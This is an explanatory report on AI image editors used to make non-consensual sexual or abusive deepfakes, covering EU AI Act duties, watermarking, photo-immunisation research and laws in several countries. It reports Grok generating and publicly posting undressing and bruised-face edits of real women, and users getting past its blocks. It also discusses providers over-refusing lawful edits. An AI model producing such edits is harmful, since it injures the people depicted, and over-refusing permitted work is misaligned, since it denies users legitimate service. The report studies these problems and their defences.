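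A more useful label would describe the change. C2PA can record the coordinates of the edit and the typed request, which could both help, but these records are optional, and a watermark for the whole picture contains neither. Gowal and colleagues list watermarks that cover only part of a picture as future work, although WAM can already mark separate areas.

### What Article 50 requires

Article 50 sets out two duties that people often confuse, marking and labelling. Marking falls on providers, who must put a machine-readable mark in pictures that their systems generate or manipulate, and must make available a way to detect it. Labelling falls on deployers, meaning people or organisations that use an AI system for professional purposes. A deployer who publishes a deepfake must disclose this in a way that people can see without any special tool, so the provider's hidden mark is not enough.

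The Act's definition of a deepfake covers manipulated pictures that resemble existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission interprets this to mean that a realistic picture can qualify even if the person in it does not exist or the deployer does not intend to deceive anyone. Some edits require only a hidden mark. Removing a passer-by from the background, for instance, may be too minor to make a photograph a deepfake, but the Commission is stricter about substantial background changes in news pictures.

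People who use AI for purely personal reasons do not have to label anything, even if they post a deepfake on social media. Anyone who regularly earns money from the activity counts as a professional. If the accounts that posted altered paparazzi pictures of celebrities were earning money from X, they would probably have to label the pictures for viewers in the EU. A teenager who posts a fake picture of a teacher would not have to label it, although other laws may apply. In both cases, the AI editor's provider must mark the picture.

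The rules also cover companies outside the EU if people in the EU use the output of their systems, except for uses that the company could not foresee or had not authorised. Open-source systems are not exempt, but Article 50 applies only to complete AI systems, not to a model on its own. So a company that publishes only the files of an open-weight editor may have no duty to mark anything, but a company that builds an app from those files has one. Hosting the pictures does not in itself give social networks a duty under Article 50, though the Commission encourages them to preserve marks.

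Article 50 took effect on 2 August 2026. According to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2026), lawmakers used a set of amendments called the AI Omnibus to give generative systems already on the market until 2 December to meet the marking duty. They did not delay the labelling duty. Pictures made before 2 August need no marks.

The maximum fine is €15 million or 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher, or whichever is lower for small companies. The marking duty has applied to most existing editors for only days, so regulators have had little time to enforce it. The Commission's guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

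### The Code of Practice

Article 50 requires marks to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable as far as technically feasible, but it does not specify a technique. The European Commission published a voluntary Code of Practice on 10 June 2026 to fill in the details. Independent experts wrote the code with contributions from more than 187 participants, according to the Commission's question-and-answer page, *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*.

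No single technique meets all four requirements, so providers that sign the Code must normally give each picture two marks: signed metadata and an invisible watermark. The Code does not name C2PA, but the IPTC, which sets technical standards for the news industry, says that no other technology meets the criteria for the metadata. Signatories must also:

- keep the marks on pictures that users upload, where this is technically feasible;
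- forbid users to remove marks deliberately;
- provide a way to detect their marks, in most cases free of charge;
- make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027.

The last of these commitments would fix a practical problem. Each detector recognises only certain watermarks, so a fact-checker may have to upload a suspicious picture to one company's tool after another. Under the Code, providers can adopt a shared system that sends each query to the right detector, or put a public signpost in the picture to show which detector to use.

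Deployers that sign the Code commit to using a visible label, and the EU provides a free icon with the letters "AI" for this purpose. The label should be easy to notice, for instance in the top corner of a picture. According to DLA Piper, the Code encourages but does not require deployers to add the word "generated" or "modified". Viewers may therefore see the same icon on an edited photograph and on a wholly synthetic picture. For obviously artistic or satirical work, deployers can put the disclosure somewhere less intrusive, such as in exhibition notes.

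By 18 November, 266 organisations had signed, including 103 that signed the section for providers, according to a list from the European Commission (2026). The providers that signed include Google, OpenAI, Meta, Microsoft and Black Forest Labs. Adobe, Alibaba and SpaceXSI, the maker of Grok, are not on the list. Their absence doesn't show that they oppose marking, given Adobe's role in C2PA. Article 50 still applies to companies that don't sign, and they have to show regulators by other means that their marks are good enough.

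WITNESS (2026), a human-rights group that works with people who film abuses, asked for stronger rules on privacy and open-weight models while the Code was still a draft. It warned that signatories would disagree about which signed metadata counts as personal data. This could matter a lot to someone who edits a photograph of police violence and does not want the file to identify them. The Commission's guidelines say marks should not involve information about the creator.

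The first draft would have imposed firm obligations on signatories that provide open-weight models. Slaughter and May (2026), another law firm, noted that the final version only encourages them to build in marks. Slaughter and May also found it unclear who would be liable if someone stripped the marks from a deepfake and spread it, since the provider might have done everything the Code required.

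### Rules in China, India and California

Other governments have made different choices about who must act, but China's Measures for Labelling AI-Generated Synthetic Content, India's 2026 amendment to its Information Technology Rules and California's AI Transparency Act all combine hidden and visible marks in some way.

| | In force from | Hidden mark | Visible label | Social networks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
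| EU | 2 August 2026 | Provider must add it | Professional users must label deepfakes | Encouraged to keep marks |
| China | 1 September 2025 | Provider must add it to the metadata | Provider must add it to realistic content such as face swaps | Must check for marks and label posts |
| India | 20 February 2026 | Service must add it where feasible | Service must add it to realistic synthetic content | Large ones must ask users to declare such content, and check |
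| California | 2 August 2026 | Providers with over a million monthly users must add it | Provider must offer users the option | Large ones must show provenance data from 2027 |

China's and India's rules reach ordinary users more directly than the EU's. In both countries, someone who posts a realistic AI-made picture on a large social network is supposed to declare it, even if the post is purely personal. California lets users choose whether to add a visible label, so a person who wants to deceive others can decline it, and viewers then depend on the hidden mark.

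India, like the EU, exempts routine edits made in good faith, such as colour correction, if they do not materially change the meaning. China, unusually, lets a provider supply a picture without a visible label if the user asks for this and accepts responsibility for labelling it. The provider must then keep a record of the request for at least six months. If the picture later turns up in a fraud, investigators may be able to find out who asked for the unlabelled version.

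## The case for protecting the photograph before it is edited

Content filters and watermarks are only as effective as the company behind the editor makes them. Photo immunisation is intended to protect people without relying on that company, by having the person in the photograph add a faint disturbance to it before posting it. Grebe, Shakibania and colleagues (2026) argue in *VETO* that people need protection "independent of the downstream operator" because anyone can run an open-weight editor without a filter or a watermark.

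In *Raising the Cost of Malicious AI-Powered Image Editing*, Salman, Khaddaj and colleagues (2023) aim only to make it harder to fake a photograph with AI, and do not expect to stop every fake.

### PhotoGuard

Researchers had already added faint disturbances to photographs to counter older face-altering programs. In 2023, Salman and colleagues at MIT adapted the idea to diffusion models. Their method, PhotoGuard, relies on a known weakness of neural networks, which can badly misread a picture after a change too small for a person to notice.

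PhotoGuard comes in two versions. The encoder attack targets the part of the model that compresses the photograph before editing. It looks for a small change that makes the compressed photograph resemble something meaningless, such as a plain grey picture:

$$\delta^{*} = \arg\min_{\|\delta\|_{\infty} \le \epsilon} \big\| E(x+\delta) - z_{\text{target}} \big\|_2^2$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $\delta$ is the change, $E$ is the encoder and $z_{\text{target}}$ is the compressed grey picture. The condition under "min" prevents any colour value in any pixel from changing by more than $\epsilon$. Salman and colleagues set this limit at 16/255, or 16 steps on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The program works out which way to shift each value to bring the compressed photograph closer to the target, shifts it slightly, and trims any change that exceeds the limit. It repeats this 200 times.

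The diffusion attack targets the whole editing process. In the formula, the complete model replaces the encoder, and the target is the picture the editor should return, again perhaps plain grey. This takes far more computation, because the program must trace the effect of each pixel through repeated rounds of noise removal. Salman and colleagues ran out of memory on a 40 GB processor, so they traced only a few rounds.

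A protected photograph should look like the original to a person. In one example, a photograph shows two men watching tennis, and a user asks the editor to put them at a wedding. If the photograph is unprotected, the editor produces a plausible wedding picture. If it is protected with the encoder attack, the men still wear wedding suits, but the picture has visible flaws. If it is protected with the diffusion attack, the suits are missing and the flaws are more obvious.

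Salman and colleagues also made 60 edits with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and compared the results for protected and unprotected copies. On a similarity scale where 1 means identical, the average was 0.58 for the encoder attack and 0.50 for the diffusion attack, compared with 0.75 for random noise of the same strength. Both attacks therefore changed the edits more than random noise did. But a low score means only that two results differ, and both could still show what the user asked for. In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei, Abdel Magid and colleagues (2026) found almost no correlation between this kind of score and protection against undressing edits.

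### Methods for newer editors

PhotoGuard does little against newer instruction-based editors. Abdel Magid, Chun and colleagues (2026), in *Copying As Defense*, adapted it to FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit, two open-weight editors. The editors still carried out 78% to 82% of requests to edit protected photographs, about the same share as for unprotected ones.

In these editors, each part of the new picture draws on the photograph, the instruction and the rest of the new picture, with weights that add up to 1:

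$$a_{\text{photo}} + a_{\text{instruction}} + a_{\text{new}} = 1$$

An earlier defence called DeContext lowers $a_{\text{photo}}$, so the editor uses the photograph less. That leaves more weight for the instruction, and the editor may carry out the request anyway. Copying-as-Defense, a method by Abdel Magid and colleagues, instead pushes $a_{\text{photo}}$ towards 1. This leaves almost no weight for the instruction, and the editor tends to return a copy of the photograph, often degraded. They tested both directions on FLUX.1 Kontext with everything else held equal. Lowering $a_{\text{photo}}$ reduced the share of successful edits from 81.6% to 80.7%, while raising it reduced the share to 5.1%.

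VETO, a method by Grebe and colleagues, makes the editor spread its weights widely over the photograph, so that it cannot pick out the details it needs. It does this by maximising the entropy of the weights, $-\sum A_{ij}\log A_{ij}$, which grows as they become more even. Like Copying-as-Defense, VETO does not require the owner to guess what a misuser will type.

NullEdit, by Huang, Wang and colleagues (2026), steers the editor towards responding as if the user had asked for no change, so it returns a natural-looking picture close to the original.

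Calculating these changes requires the editor's files, which OpenAI, Google and xAI do not release. *MIRAGE* (Nasery, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by targeting the provider's content filter instead of the image model. Its program alters a photograph until several openly available image-recognition models associate it with sexual content. The photograph still looks ordinary to a person, but the provider's filter often makes the same mistake and refuses every edit.

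| Method | Editors tested | Hosted? | Measure | Unprotected | Protected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying-as-Defense | FLUX.1 Kontext and FIBO Edit | No | Successful edits, judged by AI | 81.4% | 24.0% |
| VETO | FLUX.2 | No | Successful edits, judged by AI | 81.0% | 3.3% |
| VETO | FIBO Edit | No | Successful edits, judged by AI | 58.0% | 10.0% |
| NullEdit | Qwen-Image-Edit (celebrity portraits) | No | Score for following instructions | 0.96 | −0.90 |
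| MIRAGE | GPT-Image-2 | Yes | Edits refused | Not given | 100% |
| MIRAGE | Gemini 3.1 Flash Image | Yes | Edits refused | Not given | 88.5% |
| MIRAGE | Grok Imagine | Yes | Edits refused | Not given | 94.0% |

Results for Copying-as-Defense varied widely around the average. On full-length photographs, 5.1% of edits succeeded with FLUX.1 Kontext but 56.4% with FIBO Edit. For VETO, human raters broadly agreed with the AI judge, counting 89% of FLUX.2's edits as successful without protection and 4% with it. In both studies, an edit also counted as a failure if the person no longer looked like themselves, so a "failed" edit could still be a violent picture of someone who looks different.

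MIRAGE provides the only results in the table for hosted editors. When Nasery and colleagues tried PhotoGuard and other earlier immunisation methods on the same three services, the methods stopped only 2% to 14% of edits. But MIRAGE gives up much of the independence from the provider that immunisation was supposed to offer, because it works only if the provider runs a filter and the filter keeps making the mistake. The results for Grok changed noticeably between early and mid-June 2026, and Nasery and colleagues suspect an unannounced update. The published figures come from 10 June, and all three companies have since released newer image models. The protection also blocks honest edits, including the owner's own.

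### Protection against undressing

In *BODYBENCH*, Qiwei and colleagues tested PhotoGuard and three later methods on pictures of 648 AI-generated people. They scored each method from 0 to 1 by how well it kept nudity out of the result. Unprotected pictures scored 0.49, and PhotoGuard did worse, at 0.33. Only AdvPaint did well, at 0.95, and only if the defender had predicted exactly which area of the picture the misuser would change. A wrong prediction could lower its score to 0.39.

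Three of the four methods, including PhotoGuard, made the face much harder for a recognition program to match. That could reduce the harm, but Qiwei and colleagues consider it insufficient if the body is still sexualised, and friends might recognise the person from the setting.

These results come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old model, so they are weak evidence about the newer methods. But the main tests of Copying-as-Defense and VETO did not include undressing. Copying-as-Defense was tested on edits such as changes of clothing and scene, and VETO on ordinary, defamatory and violent edits. There is therefore little evidence on how well protection works against undressing, the misuse that gives people the strongest reason to want it.

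### Old copies, compression and new models

Immunisation cannot help with a photograph that is already online without protection, because someone who wants to misuse it can edit that copy, as *BlurGuard* (2025) acknowledges. A woman can protect the pictures she posts, but not the ones that friends, employers or a school photographer have already posted. This is a serious limit for anyone who has used social media for years.

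Social networks also compress and resize pictures, which can damage the protection. At its faintest setting, VETO became much weaker after compression. Grebe and colleagues then made a version designed to withstand such processing, and raised the limit on changes to the photograph from 4/255 to 8/255. After simulated social-media processing, edits still succeeded 55% as often as they did with unprotected photographs. MIRAGE held up better. In a test with 48 photographs, all three hosted editors still refused every picture after compression or resizing, although some other routine processing lowered the refusal rate to about three-quarters. Abdel Magid and colleagues did not test Copying-as-Defense this way. A determined person can also weaken these protections on purpose.

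A photograph may also stay online for decades, while editors change every few months. Abdel Magid and colleagues call protection "a moving target." In tests reported in *SPIN* (Gu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), PhotoGuard's encoder attack still blocked or spoiled 83% of edits by InstructPix2Pix, which dates from 2022, but it barely affected the newer FLUX.1 Kontext. The owner cannot update every copy that other people have saved.

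Protection sometimes carries over to related models. Grebe and colleagues calculated VETO's changes for one version of FLUX.2, then tested the protected pictures on four others, including a much smaller model. At most 6% of edits succeeded. But all these models belong to one family, so the result is only weak evidence that protection would carry over to an editor with a new design.

The owner also has to choose a protection once, before she knows who will misuse the photograph or how, while the misuser can try editors until one works. Researchers have begun to protect against several editors at once. A joint version of VETO cut successful edits to 1.7% on FLUX.2 and 7.7% on FIBO Edit, but it needed a limit of 12/255, three times the limit for FLUX.2 alone. Nasery and colleagues combined MIRAGE with PhotoGuard and showed a few pictures that hosted editors refused to edit and that one local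 editor could only edit badly. Both results are encouraging, but they cover only two or three known editors, and a misuser can choose from far more.

### Help from platforms and developers

Salman and colleagues anticipated several of these objections, and they advised people not to rely on PhotoGuard yet, according to VentureBeat's *MIT CSAIL unveils PhotoGuard, an AI defense against unauthorized image manipulation*. Salman hoped that social media companies would immunise the photographs people upload (PetaPixel's *‘Photoguard’ Stops Your Pictures Being Manipulated by AI* (2023)). This would protect people who have never heard of the technique, and a network could add the protection after its own compression. A camera or phone that protected each photograph as it was taken would go further, because no unprotected copy would exist.

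Processing time is an obstacle to both ideas. MIRAGE takes 15 minutes per picture on a data-centre processor, so a million pictures would take 250,000 hours. SPIN, the method of Gu and colleagues, takes about 16 seconds per picture for Stable Diffusion 3, or roughly 4,400 hours per million. A large network might manage that, but the protection works against only one editor.

The Australian Federal Police and Monash University have developed a prototype called Silverer, which ordinary people could use on their pictures before uploading them. It is designed to disrupt the training of a model on a small set of someone's photographs. Instruction-based editors don't need this training, so Silverer is not designed to stop them.

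Salman and colleagues put most of their hope in the developers of image models. A developer has its own model's files, so it could offer a service that immunises photographs against that model. It could also train each new model to fail to edit photographs that carry the old protection, so a picture posted today would stay protected against new models from every company that took part.

Such a service would also make the person in the photograph depend on companies again. A developer that cares enough to offer it may already have good filters, and one that does not care has little reason to join. Salman and colleagues seem to recognise this, since they say that policy may have to "encourage—or compel" developers to cooperate.

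## The case for banning undressing tools and holding providers responsible

Salman and colleagues thought governments might have to compel developers to help protect photographs. The EU has acted more directly against one kind of misuse. Since 2 December 2026, its AI Act has banned AI systems that make non-consensual intimate imagery, including undressing apps as well as general-purpose editors that lack adequate safeguards.

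Supporters argue that a company offering a tool that can undress people in photos should answer for the results, because the harm is foreseeable and the company is in the best position to prevent it. The person in the photo usually doesn't know that anyone is editing it, but the provider of a hosted editor can refuse the request. The provider may also earn money from the edit. Greens/EFA, a political group in the European Parliament, puts this point at the centre of its campaign in *Protect women from AI nudifier apps*. Michael McNamara, one of the two members who steered the law through Parliament, said undressing systems "industrialize" the humiliation of real people for profit, according to Tech Policy Press' *EU lawmakers move to ban AI nudifiers but enforcement remains unclear*.

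Reporters had described users asking Grok to undress people in pictures seven months before the surge, which is strong evidence that the harm was foreseeable. According to an analysis reported by Bloomberg, users made 6,700 sexually suggestive or undressed pictures an hour with Grok on 5 and 6 January, 84 times as many as the five largest deepfake websites combined. A law that banned only specialist undressing apps would not have covered any of these pictures.

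The episode also suggests that much of this misuse is easy to prevent. AI Forensics found far fewer pictures of people in minimal attire once X began to restrict Grok, although Reuters' later test suggests that the remaining cases are harder to stop.

Supporters also say that removing pictures comes too late. In *Targeted and Ignored*, Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026) searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament. They linked 50 members to sexual deepfakes, including 46 women, or about one in six of the women in Parliament. Only eight members, all women, appeared in manipulated sexual imagery that was still online, so the figure of 50 measures exposure more than finished pictures. Twenty-two members appeared on "gateway" pages, which put a politician's portrait or biography beside a link to an undressing tool. Removing finished pictures does not stop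 these pages from sending visitors to the tools.

### What the ban forbids

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed a package of amendments meant to simplify the AI Act, which did not include the ban. The Council, which represents EU governments, and the Parliament each added a version of the ban in March 2026, according to the law firm Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). Parliament approved the final package by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions (European Parliament's *AI Act*). The same vote postponed other parts of the Act, so it is a poor measure of support for the ban.

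Jarovsky (2026), in *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today*, quotes the new wording. Article 5(1), point (ba), applies to realistic pictures, video or audio of an identifiable person's intimate parts, or of an identifiable person in sexually explicit activities, made without that person's explicit consent. Much depends on four of its terms:

- "Identifiable" has the same meaning as in the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, according to Tech Policy Press. Under the GDPR a person can be identifiable indirectly, so a tattoo or a familiar bedroom might be enough even if someone has cropped out the face. A wholly invented person does not count.
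- "Realistic" presumably leaves out an obvious cartoon. It doesn't leave out a convincing nude with an "AI" label on it.
- "Intimate parts" has no list of body parts in point (ba), which matters a great deal for swimwear.
- Consent must be "freely given, specific, informed, unambiguous and explicit", and it must be for that particular picture. A woman who posed in underwear for a catalogue has not agreed to an AI-made nude.

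Point (bb) bans systems that generate or manipulate child sexual abuse material. The ban applies regardless of consent and has very narrow exceptions, such as for law enforcement (Köver, 2026, *Wie die EU sexualisierte Deepfakes eindämmen will*).

Article 5(1a) limits which providers break the law. A provider may not offer a system in the EU if its intended purpose is to make this material, even if it has safeguards. That covers an ordinary undressing app, and probably also the hidden version of an app presented as a pet-portrait tool.

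A general-purpose editor is illegal only if three things are true:

1. The forbidden material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" of the way the system works.
2. Users can get it without significant technical modification.
3. The provider lacks "reasonable and adequate" safeguards against it.

An editor that occasionally produces a nude is therefore not automatically illegal. According to Köver, if an editor fails the test, the ban applies to the part of the system that generates the forbidden content, so a chatbot could presumably keep answering questions.

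The second condition matters for open-weight editors. If someone strips the safeguards from an open model, Köver explains, the law treats the result as a new system and makes that person liable for it. This answers a concern about overregulating open-source development that Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) had raised for AlgorithmWatch, a digital-rights organisation, in *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*. But a developer who publishes a model is much easier to find than someone who modifies it at home. Shultz and colleagues want the ban to cover the misuse of open-weight models and gateway sites too.

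It is less clear how far the ban applies to ordinary users. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU ban on AI nudification apps takes effect*, writes that it covers anyone who uses an app for this purpose. However, the condition in Article 5(1a) refers to a "deployer", which in the Act means a professional user. A pupil who uses an app at home to undress a classmate in a photograph would probably fall outside the AI Act, leaving his case to national criminal law.

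### A nude, a bikini and a bruised face

Suppose a man uploads a colleague's office portrait to an AI image editor and asks it to show her nude, in a bikini or with a bruised face. In each case, the result looks real, she is recognisable and she has not consented.

The wording clearly covers fake nudes, though a provider might object that the editor invented the body, so the picture doesn't show the woman's intimate parts. Point (ba) covers systems that "generate" such pictures as well as those that manipulate them, and "generate" would have little use if the ban protected only real anatomy.

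The bikini edit is much harder to classify. Under Article 5(1b), an edit does not count as manipulation if it leaves intimate parts no more exposed than before and doesn't change the nature of any sexual activity shown. This mainly protects harmless edits, such as brightening an artistic nude. Replacing a blazer with an opaque bikini exposes far more skin, but the ban covers it only if barely covered breasts and buttocks, not just naked ones, count as exposed intimate parts. A transparent bikini would be an easier case.

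Recitals 10 to 16 of the European Union's amending law, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), give the reasons for the bans. Recitals are not binding on their own, but courts use them to interpret the articles, as *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI* notes. On a narrow reading of the ban, many of the pictures that created support for it would fall outside it, because the typical request in the Grok episode was "put her in a bikini". Pictures of children in swimwear may also fall outside it, because point (bb) relies on a 2011 directive whose definition centres on sexual conduct and on sexual organs shown for mainly sexual purposes.

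The ban appears not to cover a picture edited to show a bruised face, since it shows neither intimate parts nor sexual activity. Yet users have abused women this way, by asking Grok to add blood and bruises to photographs of them, and Grok posted the results publicly.

Canadian MPs argued over the same boundary in spring 2026 while amending Bill C-16, a criminal justice bill. They accepted a proposal from the Conservative Andrew Lawton to extend its provisions on intimate images to AI-generated and "nearly nude" pictures. Leah Gazan of the New Democratic Party proposed also including "sexualized or humiliating contexts", such as transparent bathing suits and blood or bruises, but MPs voted this down.

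| Edit | EU ban | Bill C-16 as amended | With Gazan's proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nude | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Opaque bikini | Depends on "intimate parts" | Probably, as "nearly nude" | Probably |
| Bruised face | Not covered | Apparently not covered | Covered |

The Canadian bill punishes people, while the EU ban is mainly about tools. A broad definition does more harm in a ban on tools because an editor can't determine, as a court can, whether the woman in a bikini picture agreed to it. Its provider may therefore refuse such edits for everyone, including women editing their own holiday photographs.

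### Fines and enforcement

The maximum fine is €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. For most companies the higher figure applies, but for small and medium-sized ones it is the lower, according to Jarovsky. With turnover $T$ in millions of euros, the two limits are

$$F_{\text{large}} = \max(35,\ 0.07\,T) \qquad F_{\text{small}} = \min(35,\ 0.07\,T)$$

A company with a turnover of €10 billion could therefore be fined up to €700 million, while a small undressing app that takes in €2 million a year could be fined up to €140,000. The smaller fine may not deter a seller who expects to disappear and return under another name, so it matters more whether authorities can keep such sellers' apps off the market.

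The European Commission's AI Office alone oversees AI systems whose provider also developed the underlying model and systems built into a very large online platform, according to Cuatrecasas. Grok on X appears to meet both conditions. National authorities handle most other cases, such as a small app built on another company's model. One such authority, Germany's Bundesnetzagentur, has received more than 40 new staff positions for its work under the AI Act, Köver reports. People can complain to the authorities or go directly to court, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification' apps starts to apply*.

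On the day the ban took effect, the Commission also asked Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing to stop undressing apps from spreading. It used the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms, which lets it act against the ads and app stores that bring customers to these apps. Shultz and colleagues would extend such duties to payment companies, web hosts and the firms that register domain names.

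EDRi, a European network of digital-rights groups, argues in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that lawmakers rushed the ban and should have used the Act's procedure for reviewing its list of prohibitions. It also points out that companies can still export systems that the EU prohibits.

### Investigations and lawsuits over Grok

When the Grok pictures spread in January, none of this was in force, so authorities turned to older laws.

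| Authority | Legal basis | Main steps in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ofcom, the UK communications regulator | Online safety law | Contacted X on 5 January; opened an investigation on 12 January |
| European Commission | Digital Services Act | Announced an investigation on 26 January |
| UK Information Commissioner's Office | Data protection | Opened investigations into X and xAI on 3 February |
| Ireland's Data Protection Commissioner | Data protection | Opened an investigation in February |
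| Canada's Privacy Commissioner | Privacy law | Announced on 11 June that Grok had violated the law |
| Paris prosecutors | Criminal law | Searched X's offices on 3 February; summoned Musk for 20 April |
| Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines | National blocks | Blocked Grok in January; lifted the last block on 1 February |
| US state attorneys general | Various state laws | 35 of them demanded changes on 23 January; Virginia, Oregon and New Mexico had sued by 1 December |

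The French investigation began with alleged abuse of X's algorithms and data, and later widened to include Holocaust denial and sexual deepfakes. Musk did not attend the April hearing, but prosecutors said they could continue without him. Irish police were also investigating individual reports of pictures made with Grok. They had 244 cases by 3 March, about half related to child sexual abuse material.

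Data protection law may cover more images than the AI Act ban. A photograph of an identifiable person is personal data and editing it is processing, so a company needs a lawful basis to do so. The Irish investigation also covers whether X built data protection into Grok's design and assessed the risks beforehand. These requirements apply whether or not an image shows intimate parts, so in principle the same law could cover the bikini and the bruised face. Canada's commissioner has already reached a finding on Grok's image generation.

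The blocks got the fastest response. Malaysia lifted its block after 12 days, once X had added safety measures, and the Philippines lifted its block after five, once xAI had promised to remove certain tools. These dates show how quickly a company may act when it loses access to a country, but they are weaker evidence that the measures worked, given what Reuters' reporters could still get Grok to make.

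Private plaintiffs have tried several legal theories. Some argue that Grok is a badly designed product and that the harm can occur as soon as it makes a picture, even before anyone shares it, so a court should examine its design and safeguards. This theory comes closest to the reasoning behind the AI Act ban. Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in New York on 15 January. Three teenagers from Tennessee sued in March, alleging that a Grok user had turned pictures of them into child sexual abuse images without their knowledge. They asked for damages and an immediate order to stop Grok from producing such images.

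The city of Baltimore brought a different kind of claim that month, under consumer protection law. In June the British MP Jess Asato sued for misuse of private information over fake sexualised pictures of herself. Her claim concerns a wrong done to one person, so a court doesn't have to decide how safe an image editor should be in general.

### The UK's measures

On the day Ofcom opened its investigation, the British government said that a new offence would come into force that week for people who use AI to make non-consensual intimate images. Parliament had already passed the offence in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. The government also said it planned to ban the tools themselves, known as undressing apps.

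Shultz and colleagues report that new British and American rules require platforms to take down AI-made intimate imagery within 48 hours, whereas EU law sets no fixed deadline. They also recommend that the EU borrow "failure to prevent" liability from Britain. British law already applies it to bribery, where a company can be guilty when someone acting for it pays a bribe, unless it had adequate procedures to prevent this. A similar rule for undressing tools would make a company prove that it had taken precautions, and prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone at the company intended the abuse.

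### How much protection is adequate

The most serious objection to the EU ban is that the word "adequate" is vague. Article 5 specifies neither a failure rate nor a technique. The Commission published draft guidelines on 2 December to explain how the bans apply, but they are open for comment until 8 January 2027 and may change. Providers are already liable in the meantime.

The Act requires safeguards to "reliably prevent" the forbidden material, take foreseeable misuse into account, and correct misuse that the provider observes or other people report. A provider that ignores complaints would therefore fail to comply, even if its filter was good at release. Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann had asked for similar measures, including continuous monitoring and ways to report abuse. They also wanted image editors to request consent before depicting a real person.

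It is still hard to say what "reliably" requires. In OpenAI's September tests of its current image models, forbidden sexual pictures got through on about 1% of prompts or fewer. A regulator could call that reliable, or object that even a small failure rate may leave many victims when so many people use the models.

Critics fear that providers will deal with this uncertainty by blocking lawful work. Suppose a refused lawful edit costs the provider $B$ in lost business, and an unlawful picture costs it $H$ on average in fines and legal trouble. If the chance that a request is unlawful is $q$, the provider saves money by refusing whenever

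$$q > \frac{B}{B+H}$$

With made-up values of 5 cents for $B$ and €50 for $H$, the provider would refuse any request with more than about a one-in-a-thousand chance of being unlawful. Nearly all the people it turned away at that level of risk would have done nothing wrong. They might include underwear retailers, artists who work with nude models and doctors preparing material on breast surgery. Their losses don't appear in the formula unless they take their business elsewhere. A separate dispute, over Minnesota's law on undressing tools, concerns free speech.

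Supporters can reply that a provider's liability under the ban depends on whether its whole system has reasonable safeguards, not on each picture. A provider that meets this standard faces little risk from an occasional failure, so $H$ becomes much smaller. The ban also allows consensual work and edits that expose no more than the original picture. A fixed list of techniques would give providers more certainty, but it would soon be out of date, and a company could follow the list while users found ways around it.

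This reply works well for providers that are clearly above or below the standard. An editor that undresses strangers on request fails under any interpretation of it. But a provider with decent filters and an imperfect record can't yet know whether it meets the standard, and it has the strongest reason to refuse too many requests. Final guidelines with worked examples would help, particularly if they covered swimwear.

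## The case for punishing misuse and removing images, not restricting tools

People who favour this approach regard an AI editor as a general tool, like a camera or Photoshop. They think the wrong lies in what someone does with the tool, so the law should punish that person and get the picture removed. They fear that broad limits on editors would also suppress satire, art, journalism and ordinary retouching. A law aimed at users also doesn't leave providers guessing how many requests to refuse.

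X took this position when the Grok pictures spread in January, saying that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. Musk likewise said that such users would "suffer consequences", according to the technology-policy blog Techdirt. MPR News' *U.S. appeals court blocks Minnesota law barring 'nudified' photos in XAI lawsuit* (2026) reports that xAI has since begun suing users it accuses of evading Grok's blocks to make sexual pictures of people without their consent. xAI has an obvious interest in this view, because a court that blamed only the users would have little reason to make the company pay.

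Some civil-liberties critics oppose the same laws without defending the company. Mike Masnick, who runs Techdirt, thinks people should shun undressing apps and calls what users did with Grok awful. He objects to laws so badly written that courts will strike them down. Such rulings, he argues in Techdirt, would give Musk a victory and might lead people to think the courts had approved the apps.

### The Take It Down Act

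The main American law of this kind is the Take It Down Act, which became law on 19 May 2025. It makes it a crime to knowingly publish certain intimate pictures, real or fake. According to the Justice Department's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*, publishing a fake of an adult is an offence if:

- the picture appears to show an identifiable person in a sexually explicit manner;
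- that person did not consent;
- what the picture shows is not a matter of public concern;
- the publisher meant to cause harm, or did cause it.

This offence covers only publishing, so a man who makes a nude picture of a colleague and keeps it to himself has not committed it. An ordinary edit that puts someone in a bikini is probably not explicit enough to count either.

Since 19 May 2026, the Act has also required platforms to remove such pictures, and any identical copies, within 48 hours of a valid request. The requirement covers websites, apps and online services that provide a forum for users' content, according to the law firm Orrick's *Nonconsensual Intimate Images Online* (2026). The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, can seek $53,088 for each violation. It has opened a website for complaints about platforms that don't comply and sent warning letters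 to a dozen websites in May, Newsroom America reported.

The first person convicted under the Act was James Strahler, an Ohio man who pleaded guilty in April 2026. He had more than 100 web-based AI models on his phone and had posted over 700 images to a website dedicated to child sexual abuse. He received 15 years in prison, according to 404 Media's *First 'Take It Down Act' Sentencing Puts Man Behind Bars*. But he had also admitted cyberstalking and producing obscene depictions of child abuse, so his sentence is weak evidence of what someone would get for publishing a single fake.

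In June American authorities used the Act to seize two web domains that had published hundreds of thousands of sexual deepfakes of famous women. Italian police had alerted the Americans, who shared evidence with France, where police arrested a suspect. Cole (2026) reported in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* that New York prosecutors seized 12 more sites in September, with fakes of 1,200 people. Seizures like these can remove far more pictures at once than individual requests can.

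### The British offence of creating a picture

The law in England and Wales applies earlier, when a picture is made or requested. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, it is a crime to intentionally create a fake intimate picture of an adult who does not consent, unless the maker reasonably believes the adult consents. Asking someone else to create one is also an offence. Prosecutors don't have to show that the maker shared the picture or wanted to cause distress, though a defendant can argue that he had a reasonable excuse. Older laws already cover sexual pictures of children, including fakes.

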